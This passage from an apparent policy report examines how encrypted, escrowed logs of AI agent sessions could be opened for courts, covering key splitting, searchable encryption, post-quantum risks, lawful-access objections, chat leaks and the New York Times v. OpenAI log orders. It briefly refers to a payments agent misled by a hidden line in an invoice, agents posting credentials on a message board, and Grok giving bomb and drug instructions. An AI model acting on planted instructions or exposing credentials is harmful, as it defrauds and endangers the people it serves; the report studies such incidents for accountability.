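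If a hacker steals one share, the custodians can replace all the shares without changing the secret. In the small example, they add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, and the secret is still 7. A thief who has the first custodian's old share, 10, and later steals the second's new one, 1, calculates 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which gives 8 instead of 7. Refreshing the shares every few months would force a thief to steal three within the same period, but only if the custodians erase their old shares. If a custodian loses its share, any three of the others can calculate a replacement, because it is another point on the same curve.

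### Finding the right session

The custodians can open a single session only if someone identifies it. The supplier knows the invoice number and roughly when the payment was due, but not the session's identifier.

*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) proposed a log that investigators can search while it stays encrypted. As the software writes each entry, it picks out keywords, such as the supplier's name and the account number, and encrypts a copy of the entry's key under each one. An investigator asks the keyholder for permission to search for one term, and the keyholder returns a search key for that term. The investigator tries the search key on every entry, and it opens only those that contain the term.

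A search key for a common word such as "invoice" would open nearly the whole log of a payments agent, so a judge would need to approve the exact term. *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) describes a method that limits each search to authorised keywords within a specific period, such as the supplier's name on 3 March. The method also assures investigators that they have received every matching record. This helps if a firm tries to hide results, but it can't cover a payment that the firm never logged.

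Keyword search also works only for terms indexed in advance. The supplier's name is an obvious term to index, but nobody would have indexed the hidden line in the invoice. The search that worked best in the Hugging Face inquiry was for any agent that had accessed the main message board. It would work on a sealed log only if the software had indexed the addresses of the servers that agents contacted.

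For most disputes, a few readable fields are probably enough: the session's identifier, its start and end times, the model version, the escrow key's number and the deletion date. The payments firm could add each payment's reference number. The bank has the same number next to the $84,000 transfer, so the supplier's lawyer could name the session in the court application without searching anything. A random reference number reveals little to anyone who doesn't have the bank's records.

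Readable fields can still reveal a lot. The times of a law firm's sessions, together with client names, would show whom it was working for and when. A plain hash of an eight-digit account number doesn't hide it, because an ordinary computer can test all 100 million possibilities in about a minute.

### Making mass opening expensive

Session keys and narrow searches limit what honest custodians release, but they don't stop three dishonest custodians from opening everything. In *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1996) called this the main objection to the escrow plans of their day, all of which assumed complete trust in the authority and its trustees. Officials might break the rules, or a worse government might replace them and inherit the keys.

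One response is partial key escrow, in which the custodians can recover only part of each key and must find the rest by trial and error. Suppose they are missing 48 bits of every session key. At a billion guesses a second, a computer would find the missing bits of one key in

2⁴⁷ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 141,000 seconds,

or about 1.6 days on average. That is a tolerable delay in a lawsuit. A log of 90,000 sessions would take the same computer about 400 years. But an agency with 4,000 such computers could finish in five weeks, so partial escrow puts a price on mass opening and doesn't prevent it.

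The firm could also cheat by withholding more bits than it agreed to. Bellare and Goldwasser's verifiable version, which they summarise in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, lets the custodians confirm that they could find the missing part with the expected amount of work. It also addresses early recovery, a problem in some public-key designs where an authority can do the guessing before it gets the escrowed part, then open everything as soon as it seizes the shares. The guarantee assumes that nobody finds a faster method than guessing, and anyone setting the number of missing bits has to predict the price of computing years ahead.

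*A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) uses no custodians. Instead, opening each business record takes a set amount of computing, with network traffic logs as the example. The company that stores the records chooses the amount, aiming to make mass surveillance impractical while still allowing real investigations. Wright and Varia's wider proposal, known as crypto crumpling, adds a much harder "gatekeeper" puzzle that anyone must solve before starting on individual records. Varia told Route Fifty (*Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum*, 2018) that the puzzle might change every year or two, and that only law enforcement and nation states should be able to solve it.

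Crumpling leaves no escrow key for a hacker to steal from a custodian. But anyone who can pay for the computing can open the records, whether or not a judge has agreed. A foreign intelligence service could do so, while the supplier, with $84,000 at stake, probably couldn't afford to. Crumpling therefore suits a log meant for national security cases much better than one meant for payment disputes. Wright expected technology companies to oppose any law that required crumpling, and he called what would persuade them to adopt it "the key question going forward".

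### Making every opening public

Mass opening is also harder if the public can count the openings. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this for US surveillance orders, which courts often keep secret while an investigation continues. Judges, police and companies each publish a cryptographic commitment to what they have done, which hides the order but stops anyone from changing it later. They then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could prove, for example, that it handed over no more than the order allowed. The courts can also compute national totals without showing each other their own figures.

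Frankle and colleagues found that the system was fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. The system proves that the published commitments are consistent with each other, but it depends on people publishing them. If an official opens a log without an order and tells nobody, there is no commitment to check.

*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) closes part of this gap for phones and computers. Its design forces investigators to leave one public log entry for each device they target, so mass interception would be visible in the log. An oversight board checks every entry against a warrant. A sealed AI log could similarly require one public entry for each session investigators unseal.

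*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes that the encryption itself enforce such rules. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the master key should be unusable if the warrant breaks the agreed policy or nobody has created the audit trail. Even someone who stole the key would then have to leave a public record to use it. The 2021 paper defines these properties precisely and proves that its designs satisfy them under certain assumptions.

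Those assumptions are a serious obstacle for AI logs. One of their designs works only for data encrypted after a warrant takes effect. Investigators wouldn't seek a warrant for records of an invoice until money had gone missing, so an escrowed log needs their other design, which can open older data. That design relies on witness encryption, which locks data so that it opens only for someone who can prove a chosen fact, such as that a valid warrant is on the public record. No practical version of witness encryption existed when they published.

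For now, a payments firm's custodians could follow the same rule without the exotic mathematics. Each would run software that refuses to use the custodian's share of the key until a commitment to the court order appears on a public log, with one entry for each session. This is weaker than what Green and colleagues want, because three dishonest custodians could replace the software, but it would still catch an official who obtains a valid order for one session and then asks the custodians to decrypt a thousand.

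### Deleting a log by destroying its key

A firm that promises to delete its logs after a year has to find every copy, including those on backup tapes. If the logs are encrypted, the firm can instead destroy all copies of the key, which makes the logs unreadable.

Deleting old sessions by destroying the escrow key works badly if one key covers the whole log, because recent sessions would be deleted too. The custodians could instead create a new key every month and destroy each one when that month's sessions are due for deletion. If any three of five shares can reconstruct a key, three custodians destroying theirs is enough, since the remaining two shares reveal nothing about it. Deletion therefore works even if two custodians secretly keep their shares, which is useful because custodians can't prove that they haven't kept copies.

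If the supplier's lawyer demands that the 3 March session be preserved, the custodians shouldn't have to keep the whole month's records. Before they destroy the March key, they can unwrap that session's key and wrap it again under a separate key for disputed records. The rest of the month's records are then destroyed on schedule, except for the hashes needed to verify the preserved session.

### How long the encryption will last

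A sealed log has to resist attack for longer than the firm keeps it, because a thief can keep a stolen copy after the firm deletes the original. The two layers of encryption differ in how well they hold up over time. AES-256 looks likely to stay secure. In slides from March 2026, Regenscheid (2026), who works on NIST's encryption standards, states that ciphers of this type remain approved if they provide at least 128 bits of security. Shamir's shares don't become less secure over time, because no computer can recover the secret from fewer shares than the scheme requires.

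The wrapped keys are the weak point because a large enough quantum computer could break most public-key encryption in use. That encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as in RSA, or of solving certain problems about elliptic curves. Nobody has built such a computer, but NIST has already standardised post-quantum replacements, which rely on other mathematics. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older methods. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST would discourage them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

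Within six weeks, those dates looked late. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and that they would migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their transition.

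*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have pieced together. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that researchers had broken P-256, a very common elliptic curve. However, cryptographers may call a cipher broken long before anyone can read messages encrypted with it. None of this is confirmed, but nobody designing a log today should wrap its keys with RSA or elliptic curves alone.

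Breaking the encryption would do far more damage to an escrowed log than to a single message. Someone who could calculate the private key from the escrow public key could unwrap every session under it without approaching a custodian. Changing the key monthly would limit the loss to one month of sessions per broken key. Destroying the shares would also no longer effectively delete the log, because an attacker with an old backup could recalculate the private key. Firms should therefore delete the encrypted entries as well, wherever they can find them. They cannot delete copies that thieves already have, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now.

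Post-quantum wrapping takes little storage. With the middle strength of ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for this purpose, each wrapped key needs 1,088 extra bytes, or about 98 MB for 90,000 sessions. ML-KEM decryption is harder to divide among custodians than decryption with the older methods. A simpler design would split each session key into five shares and encrypt one to each custodian's ML-KEM key. This takes more than 5 KB per session and leaves no master key to steal, but the custodians can no longer refresh the shares, which are fixed in the log. The searchable log of Waters and colleagues would also need new mathematics, since it relies on elliptic curves.

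ML-KEM is fairly new, and its security relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that were found by AI. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers judged that these results don't threaten systems in use. A hybrid would still be sensible, because it combines an older method with a post-quantum one and an attacker has to break both. NIST accepts that hybrids may help during the transition but warns that they add cost and complexity. If elliptic curves turn out to be as weak as the rumours suggest, an older method based on them won't add much protection.

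The signatures on a log's deposited hashes have the same problem. Someone who could forge a witness's old signature could backdate a false log. Witnesses can prevent this by signing the old hashes again with a post-quantum method while the original signatures are still trustworthy.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses the ability to swap algorithms over faith in any one of them. For a sealed log, the firm can do this by adding a post-quantum layer of encryption around the old wrapped keys. The custodians would then remove both layers, one session at a time, when a court asks. This is safer than having the custodians unwrap every session key and wrap it again with the new method, which would be the mass opening that the scheme is supposed to prevent.

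## Security objections to stored access, applied to AI logs

A sealed log depends on custodians to keep their shares safe for years and use them only when a court orders it. Many security specialists doubt that any institution can promise this. They object to exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read otherwise encrypted data. They developed their case mostly for phone calls, messages and locked phones, and it applies only partly to AI logs.

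### The technical case since 1997

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the key recovery plans that followed the Clipper chip. All eleven authors returned to the subject with four new colleagues in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They concluded that exceptional access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, and they had four main objections.

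**Forward secrecy.** Many modern systems, including the payments firm's, erase each session's key so that a later break-in can't expose earlier sessions. Escrow requires keeping some key that can still decrypt those sessions. Abelson and colleagues point out that if the police want to look back over a year of data, a year of data is at risk.

The payments firm's log therefore keeps only some of this protection, because the custodians' private key still opens every session. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues described a very similar design, in which software encrypts every session key with one recovery centre's public key, and called it "among the worst possible designs from a robustness point of view". Splitting the private key among five custodians is an improvement, but changing it every month helps less than it seems. If the firm keeps logs for a year, each custodian holds shares of about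 twelve keys at any time, and a thief who copies everything three custodians hold can reconstruct the keys for the whole year.

**Complexity.** Most escrow designs published by 1997, including the NSA's, turned out to have flaws. In addition to the cryptography, the system needs a custodian to check who is asking, whether the order is genuine, and which session and dates it covers, then send the key securely and record the release. In the United States, over 17,000 law enforcement agencies could have made such requests. If logs are also available for civil disputes, private lawyers could request access too, so it would be sensible for custodians to accept orders only from a short list of courts.

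Authenticated encryption also poses a problem because it uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has changed it. Anyone who receives the key for the 3 March session can read the invoice and also write a different one that decrypts correctly. The hash that the firm deposited in March would expose the substitution, so this problem is less serious for a sealed log than for a messaging service.

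**Concentrated targets.** An auditor who acts as custodian for 1,000 firms holds key shares for all of them, which makes the auditor a target for attackers. Splitting keys reduces the danger, but Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key even in two at least doubles the custodians' costs. Custodians can also relax their security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor of the firm whose log they guard.

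Abelson and colleagues considered jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle. German companies may not want a system that the US government can open, and it is hard to imagine a custodian that both the US and Chinese governments would accept. Threshold schemes don't solve this. Suppose the payments firm has two custodians in the United States, two in Germany and one in Japan, and three must act together to open the logs. No single government can force three of them to act, which means the American judge who hears the supplier's case can't either.

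### Speed, secrecy and scale

Many of these difficulties come from what the police wanted in the 1990s. Abelson and colleagues list four requirements: access without the user's knowledge, adoption around the world, keys within two hours at any time of day, and coverage of live communications as well as stored files. A log for investigating AI incidents could work without any of them.

The supplier's lawsuit will last months, so the custodians can keep their key shares offline and take a week to check an order. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues argued that offline storage and split keys were impractical because the police needed access quickly. The firm can also receive notice that the logs are being opened, which lets it tell the court if an order is forged or too broad. Secret access removes the vigilance of the key's owner, which the 1997 report calls the first line of defence. Escrow for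 AI logs also doesn't require every AI user in the world to join.

These concessions would have to survive political pressure. The police may want secrecy when the firm itself is a suspect, and an agency investigating an attack won't want to wait a week. If the custodians must provide fast, secret access in emergencies, most of the 1997 objections apply again. Even without such access, somebody has to protect a very sensitive key for a long time.

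### The Athens wiretaps

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the best-known case of intruders using a lawful access system. In August 2004, the intruders installed hidden software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers and a US embassy employee.

The intruders used a wiretapping function that Ericsson, which made Vodafone's switches, had included in a software upgrade in 2003, so they didn't have to write their own system for copying calls. Normally a second program lists the taps that a court has authorised, and an audit can compare this list with the taps that are running. Vodafone hadn't bought that program, so it had no means of noticing unauthorised taps. The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software to start taps directly and hide them from technicians.

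Vodafone began investigating only because undelivered text messages produced errors in January 2005. Ericsson found the hidden software in March, and Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal four days later, which probably warned the intruders. That July, Vodafone wiped access logs while upgrading two servers, and destroyed a site's visitor books under its normal retention policy. The authorities fined Vodafone €76 million. Two years after the discovery, nobody had publicly identified the intruders.

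The Athens case is strong evidence that an access system can be dangerous even when its owner doesn't use it. An escrowed log has a safer structure, since no single machine can decrypt it, whereas Vodafone's switches handled unencrypted calls. Supporters of better logs can also cite the case, because missing records hampered the Greek investigators. In his blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis wrote that logging and proper process were both badly lacking.

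### Salt Typhoon and the investigators' own systems

In the more recent American case, a group called Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to China, broke into at least nine telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the intruders stole call records, accessed some people's private communications and copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026) reports that the hack reached the providers' wiretapping systems.

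The public evidence on Salt Typhoon shows that the attackers got at wiretap data once they were inside, which supports the objection about concentrated targets. It does not show that wiretap systems let them in, although people often cite the case as proof of that. The attackers could have stolen ordinary call records from a network with no wiretap system.

A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks. Gallagher reports that the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the attacks. Nobody can verify that claim, but it is a good argument for publishing audits of custodians.

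Attackers also target investigators' systems. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance, and it later classified the breach as a "major incident", as Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports. The network held "returns from legal process", meaning data that companies had already handed over, according to the FBI's notice to Congress, quoted in Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). In mid-2025, suspected Russian-linked hackers had also broken into the federal courts' case management system and reportedly tried to alter records, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*.

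A court that holds a share of the key should keep that share well away from the computers that hold its case files. The custodians can protect a session only until they open it. If they send the 3 March entries to the police and both sides' lawyers, they create at least three new readable copies on systems they don't control. A court could reduce this risk by letting experts read the entries on one isolated computer.

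### Narrower proposals and the answers to them

The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) tried to shift the debate from principles to specific designs. According to IT World Canada's *US report proposes framework for government to get at encrypted data*, the committee acknowledged each side's main point, that government access would weaken security to some degree and that lack of access hampers investigations. The committee drew up eight questions to ask of any proposal, on matters such as effectiveness, security, privacy, cost and oversight. It applied them to three proposals without ruling on any of them.

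Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a design called CLEAR, in which a phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Police with a warrant and the phone in hand send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which decrypts it in a secure vault. Using the passcode permanently freezes the phone, so the owner can tell that somebody has opened it and the police can't alter its contents.

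The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way to exploit this system. A criminal who has stolen a victim's phone builds a fake phone that displays the victim's encrypted passcode, then arranges for the police to seize the fake. The police get a valid warrant, obtain the real passcode and type it into the fake phone, which transmits it to the criminal. Several people who had worked on the 1997 report added that manufacturers would have to use the vault too often to protect it as well as a key that rarely leaves a safe.

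Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed storing the passcode in a component on the phone. The component would release the passcode only to someone who has the manufacturer's authorisation and has had physical possession of the phone for a set time, such as 72 hours. This rules out secret searches of a phone that its owner is still using. It doesn't protect the owner if a hostile government seizes the phone and can pressure the manufacturer.

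In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which included former officials and security experts, narrowed the question further to data stored on phones, where it thought a constructive debate was most likely. It set aside encrypted communications in transit. The group did not endorse a design, but it wanted any method of opening one phone to be useless for opening phones in bulk.

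Parts of these proposals suit inference logs well, since they are also stored data. Custodians could wait 72 hours after announcing an order, which would give the payments firm time to object. But in a close equivalent of Tromer's attack, someone could copy a stranger's wrapped session key into their own log, start a lawsuit over that log and have the custodians unwrap the key. To prevent this, the software should bind each wrapped key to its firm and session, and the custodians should check both against the order and the deposited hashes.

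### The UK's demand on Apple

The jurisdiction problem is now before a British tribunal. The case concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even when the law requires it to. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting for British users after receiving a technical capability notice, a government order to maintain the ability to help investigators. For almost two years, the government refused to confirm that the notice existed.

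The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, ended that refusal on 19 November 2026, when it confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the tribunal reasoned that confirmation would give adversaries no information they couldn't find elsewhere. The notice's terms remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

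The government reportedly withdrew one notice and then issued a second that applies only to the UK, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). As of 21 November, new British users still couldn't turn the setting on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but Apple had set no deadline. The setting remains available in other countries.

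The government says that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep providing help it has given for years, and that safeguards apply. But if Apple must now hold keys that it designed its systems not to hold, the notice demands more than that wording suggests. Apple questions whether the law lets the government regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary.

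A sealed AI log could face a similar order. A government might secretly tell a custodian to keep its March shares past their deletion date, or tell a software supplier to save an extra copy of each session key. The law might then prohibit the custodian from recording the opening on a public log. Having custodians in several countries would make a secret order harder to carry out, but it would have the drawback already described for the American judge.

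### Four settings for an AI log

How much a sealed log adds to the danger depends on what existed before it.

| Setting | Forward secrecy | Complexity | Concentrated target | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider already stores readable logs | Already lost for as long as the logs last | Adds keys and custodians | Smaller, if the sealed log replaces the readable one | Courts can already demand the logs |
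| Zero data retention | Lost for the first time | Adds storage, keys and custodians | New | Courts gain something to demand |
| Private inference | Lost, against a published promise | Requires a redesign | New, and possibly very large | One country's rule may remove the service there |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Depends on the user | Adds software that the user can remove | Small unless logs go to a central store | Rules stop at the border, but model files don't |

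The security case for sealing is strongest when a provider already keeps readable logs, because employees and hackers would lose access they have today. But the sealed log has to replace the readable one. If a provider keeps readable logs for 30 days and adds a sealed log that lasts a year, it only adds risk. A thief who breaks into its storage still gets 30 days of text, and one who also obtains three custodians' shares gets the rest of the year. Many providers need readable text to detect misuse, so they may not be able to give it up straight away, but they could shorten the readable period to a few days and seal everything after that.

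**Zero data retention.** If a provider retains no data, a mandate would create the store that its customers paid to avoid, and all four objections would apply in full. But a customer such as a bank may keep its own record of what its agents did, and sealing that record could reduce access in the same way as at a provider. A regulator should therefore ask who already has the text before deciding that somebody must store it.

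**Private inference.** Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that its servers delete each request after answering it and that even its administrators can't read it. The user's phone enforces part of this promise. It encrypts requests only for servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public, append-only log, where researchers can inspect it.

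To keep an escrowed copy, Apple would have to change that software. It would then have to either list the new version publicly or build phones that accept unlisted software, so it would be hard to comply in secret. The British dispute suggests that Apple might withdraw the service instead. A less damaging option is a log on the user's own phone. An iPhone can already show its owner a report of recent requests to Private Cloud Compute. A log like this wouldn't satisfy investigators who suspect the owner, but it could help an owner who has suffered harm, without creating a store of logs at Apple.

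**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download one of these models, run it at home and delete the logging code. A law against deleting it would be almost impossible to enforce without inspecting private computers, and people who mean harm would be the most likely to delete it, as critics said of Clipper. It is much more practical to require businesses to keep logs for certain activities than to require logging in every model. For example, a financial regulator could require a log from any firm whose agents make payments, whichever model they use, and punish the firm if it can't produce one.

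### Leaks of AI conversations

AI conversations have leaked repeatedly without any escrow system. On 29 January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that a DeepSeek database was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's software. Anyone who found the database could also have taken control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

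In the summer of 2025, search engines listed conversations that people had shared by link. The news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 from xAI's Grok. ChatGPT users had ticked a box to make their chats discoverable, though many probably didn't understand what that meant. Grok users hadn't been warned that their shared chats could appear in search results.

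More exposures followed in early 2026. Wired reported that a web portal for Bondu, an AI toy, let anyone with a Google account read about 50,000 of the toy's conversations with children. 404 Media reported that an app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through a badly configured database. Wiz found a similar fault at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

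| Leak | Material exposed | Would sealing the log have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over 1 million log lines | Mostly, if DeepSeek had kept no readable copy |
| ChatGPT links, summer 2025 | Nearly 100,000 conversations | No, users had published copies |
| Grok links, August 2025 | Over 370,000 conversations | No, users had created public links |
| Bondu, January 2026 | About 50,000 conversations | No, the portal existed to display them |
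| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | About 300 million messages | No, the app needed readable histories |
| Moltbook, early 2026 | 1.5 million agents' access tokens, plus private messages | No, agents needed to read the messages |

Only the DeepSeek leak involved the kind of record that a company might seal. The others came from working copies or public links, and keeping a sealed log as well would have made no difference. Encrypting chat histories with keys on users' devices would have helped Chat & Ask AI's customers far more. None of these companies used escrow, so the absence of a stolen escrow key in the six leaks isn't evidence that escrow is safe. But the leaks show how often companies fail at simpler tasks, such as putting a password on a database, which is a reason to doubt that thousands of deployers would all manage escrow properly.

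### Passwords, trade secrets and dangerous answers

An agent's log can be worth more to a thief than a chat history because it may contain working credentials. Some private messages on Moltbook contained working keys for OpenAI's services, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach posted credentials on their message board. The payments firm's log might contain bank access tokens as well as account numbers. Software that replaces sensitive data with placeholders will miss some credentials, so the firm should also use ones that expire within hours, which would be useless to a thief who opens the log a year later.

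Trade secrets can remain sensitive long after they are logged. In 2023 Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. A year of sealed logs from a chip designer's coding agents could contain most of its current product. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data also raises privacy concerns, even when organisations replace names with codes, because researchers have shown how to re-identify people. Details that make a log useful to an investigator, such as dates, amounts and unusual events, often also identify people.

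Some logged answers are dangerous to disclose. The Grok conversations that Forbes found included instructions for making drugs and a bomb. If a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, investigators need the exact text to establish what the model contributed, but a court that files the text as ordinary evidence could spread it more widely than the model did. The custodians could release the key for such entries only to a cleared expert, who would tell the court whether the instructions would have worked.

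## How courts and investigators obtain AI logs

The protection a seal gives a log depends on which legal demands can force it open. So far, American courts have mostly dealt with ordinary, readable AI logs. The largest dispute began with a copyright claim unrelated to most of the people whose chats it affected.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York handles them together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it repeated their articles to users.

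In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes, refused to order OpenAI to keep all chats but asked whether it could separate or anonymise those that users wanted deleted. The publishers later presented figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial, and OpenAI still didn't say whether it would save any of this data voluntarily. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

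OpenAI asked for reconsideration two days later, and Wang refused the day after that. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the order vastly overbroad and said it conflicted with the company's promise to delete chats within 30 days. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers who used the API without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version. If a similar order had applied to the developer in the invoice case, its copy of the 3 March session would have survived past 2 April because of a copyright dispute unrelated to the incident.

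Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats, even though it may be true of some users, because people also delete questions about their health or their marriages.

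Two users tried to intervene and failed. One of them, Aidan Hunt, said he learned of the retention by chance from an online forum. In a filing quoted on Slashdot, he argued that the order amounted to a "mass surveillance program" and warned that ChatGPT's answers often restate the user's question. Wang replied that a private company saving data for a lawsuit isn't surveillance. This seems right, but the reply didn't address Hunt's more practical complaint that nobody had told him.

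OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it has already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also continue to save logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are.

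### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first demanded 1.4 billion. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

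The sample comes from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The preservation order had alarmed users by saving their deleted chats, but the sample excludes both deleted and temporary chats, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025).

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the judges' reasoning. Wang accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards were enough:

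1. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI stores, at most about one in a thousand.
2. OpenAI would remove identifying details.
3. A protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the chats.

Chats unrelated to news were still relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Stein added that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein distinguished secretly recorded phone calls from text that users had voluntarily given to OpenAI and that OpenAI had lawfully stored.

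The publishers had good reason to want the whole sample, because otherwise they would have had to trust the results of OpenAI's own search. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's first search found only about 30% of the relevant activity. But Stein's point about voluntary disclosure would apply less strongly to an escrowed log. If the law required the payments firm to record everything its agent received, the supplier whose invoice ended up in the log would not have volunteered anything.

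### The case since January 2026

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested with others, and redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable". They want the judge to tell the jury that complete logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their articles. OpenAI responded that it will "continue defending our users' privacy" (MTSU, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

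On 4 September, both sides asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. He had not ruled on the requests for judgment by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

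The argument about redaction would also arise with sealed logs. Software that removes personal details would probably remove bank account numbers, and in the invoice case the account number is the main fact in dispute.

### Logs kept for one purpose and used for another

OpenAI stored most of these chats so that its users could return to them, and the publishers obtained them for a copyright case. Litigants could request a log kept for AI incidents in the same way. In American civil cases, a party can demand relevant records that the other side controls and can subpoena records from outsiders. The payments firm's contract with its custodians might let them open the log only after an incident, but a private contract doesn't bind a court. Only a statute could reliably keep the log out of a divorce case or a dispute over unpaid overtime, for example.

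Escrow would at least make a very broad request difficult to fulfill. To produce 20 million sessions, the custodians would have to unwrap 20 million keys and, under the rule proposed earlier, publish an entry for each one. Nobody could redact the sessions until the custodians had opened them.

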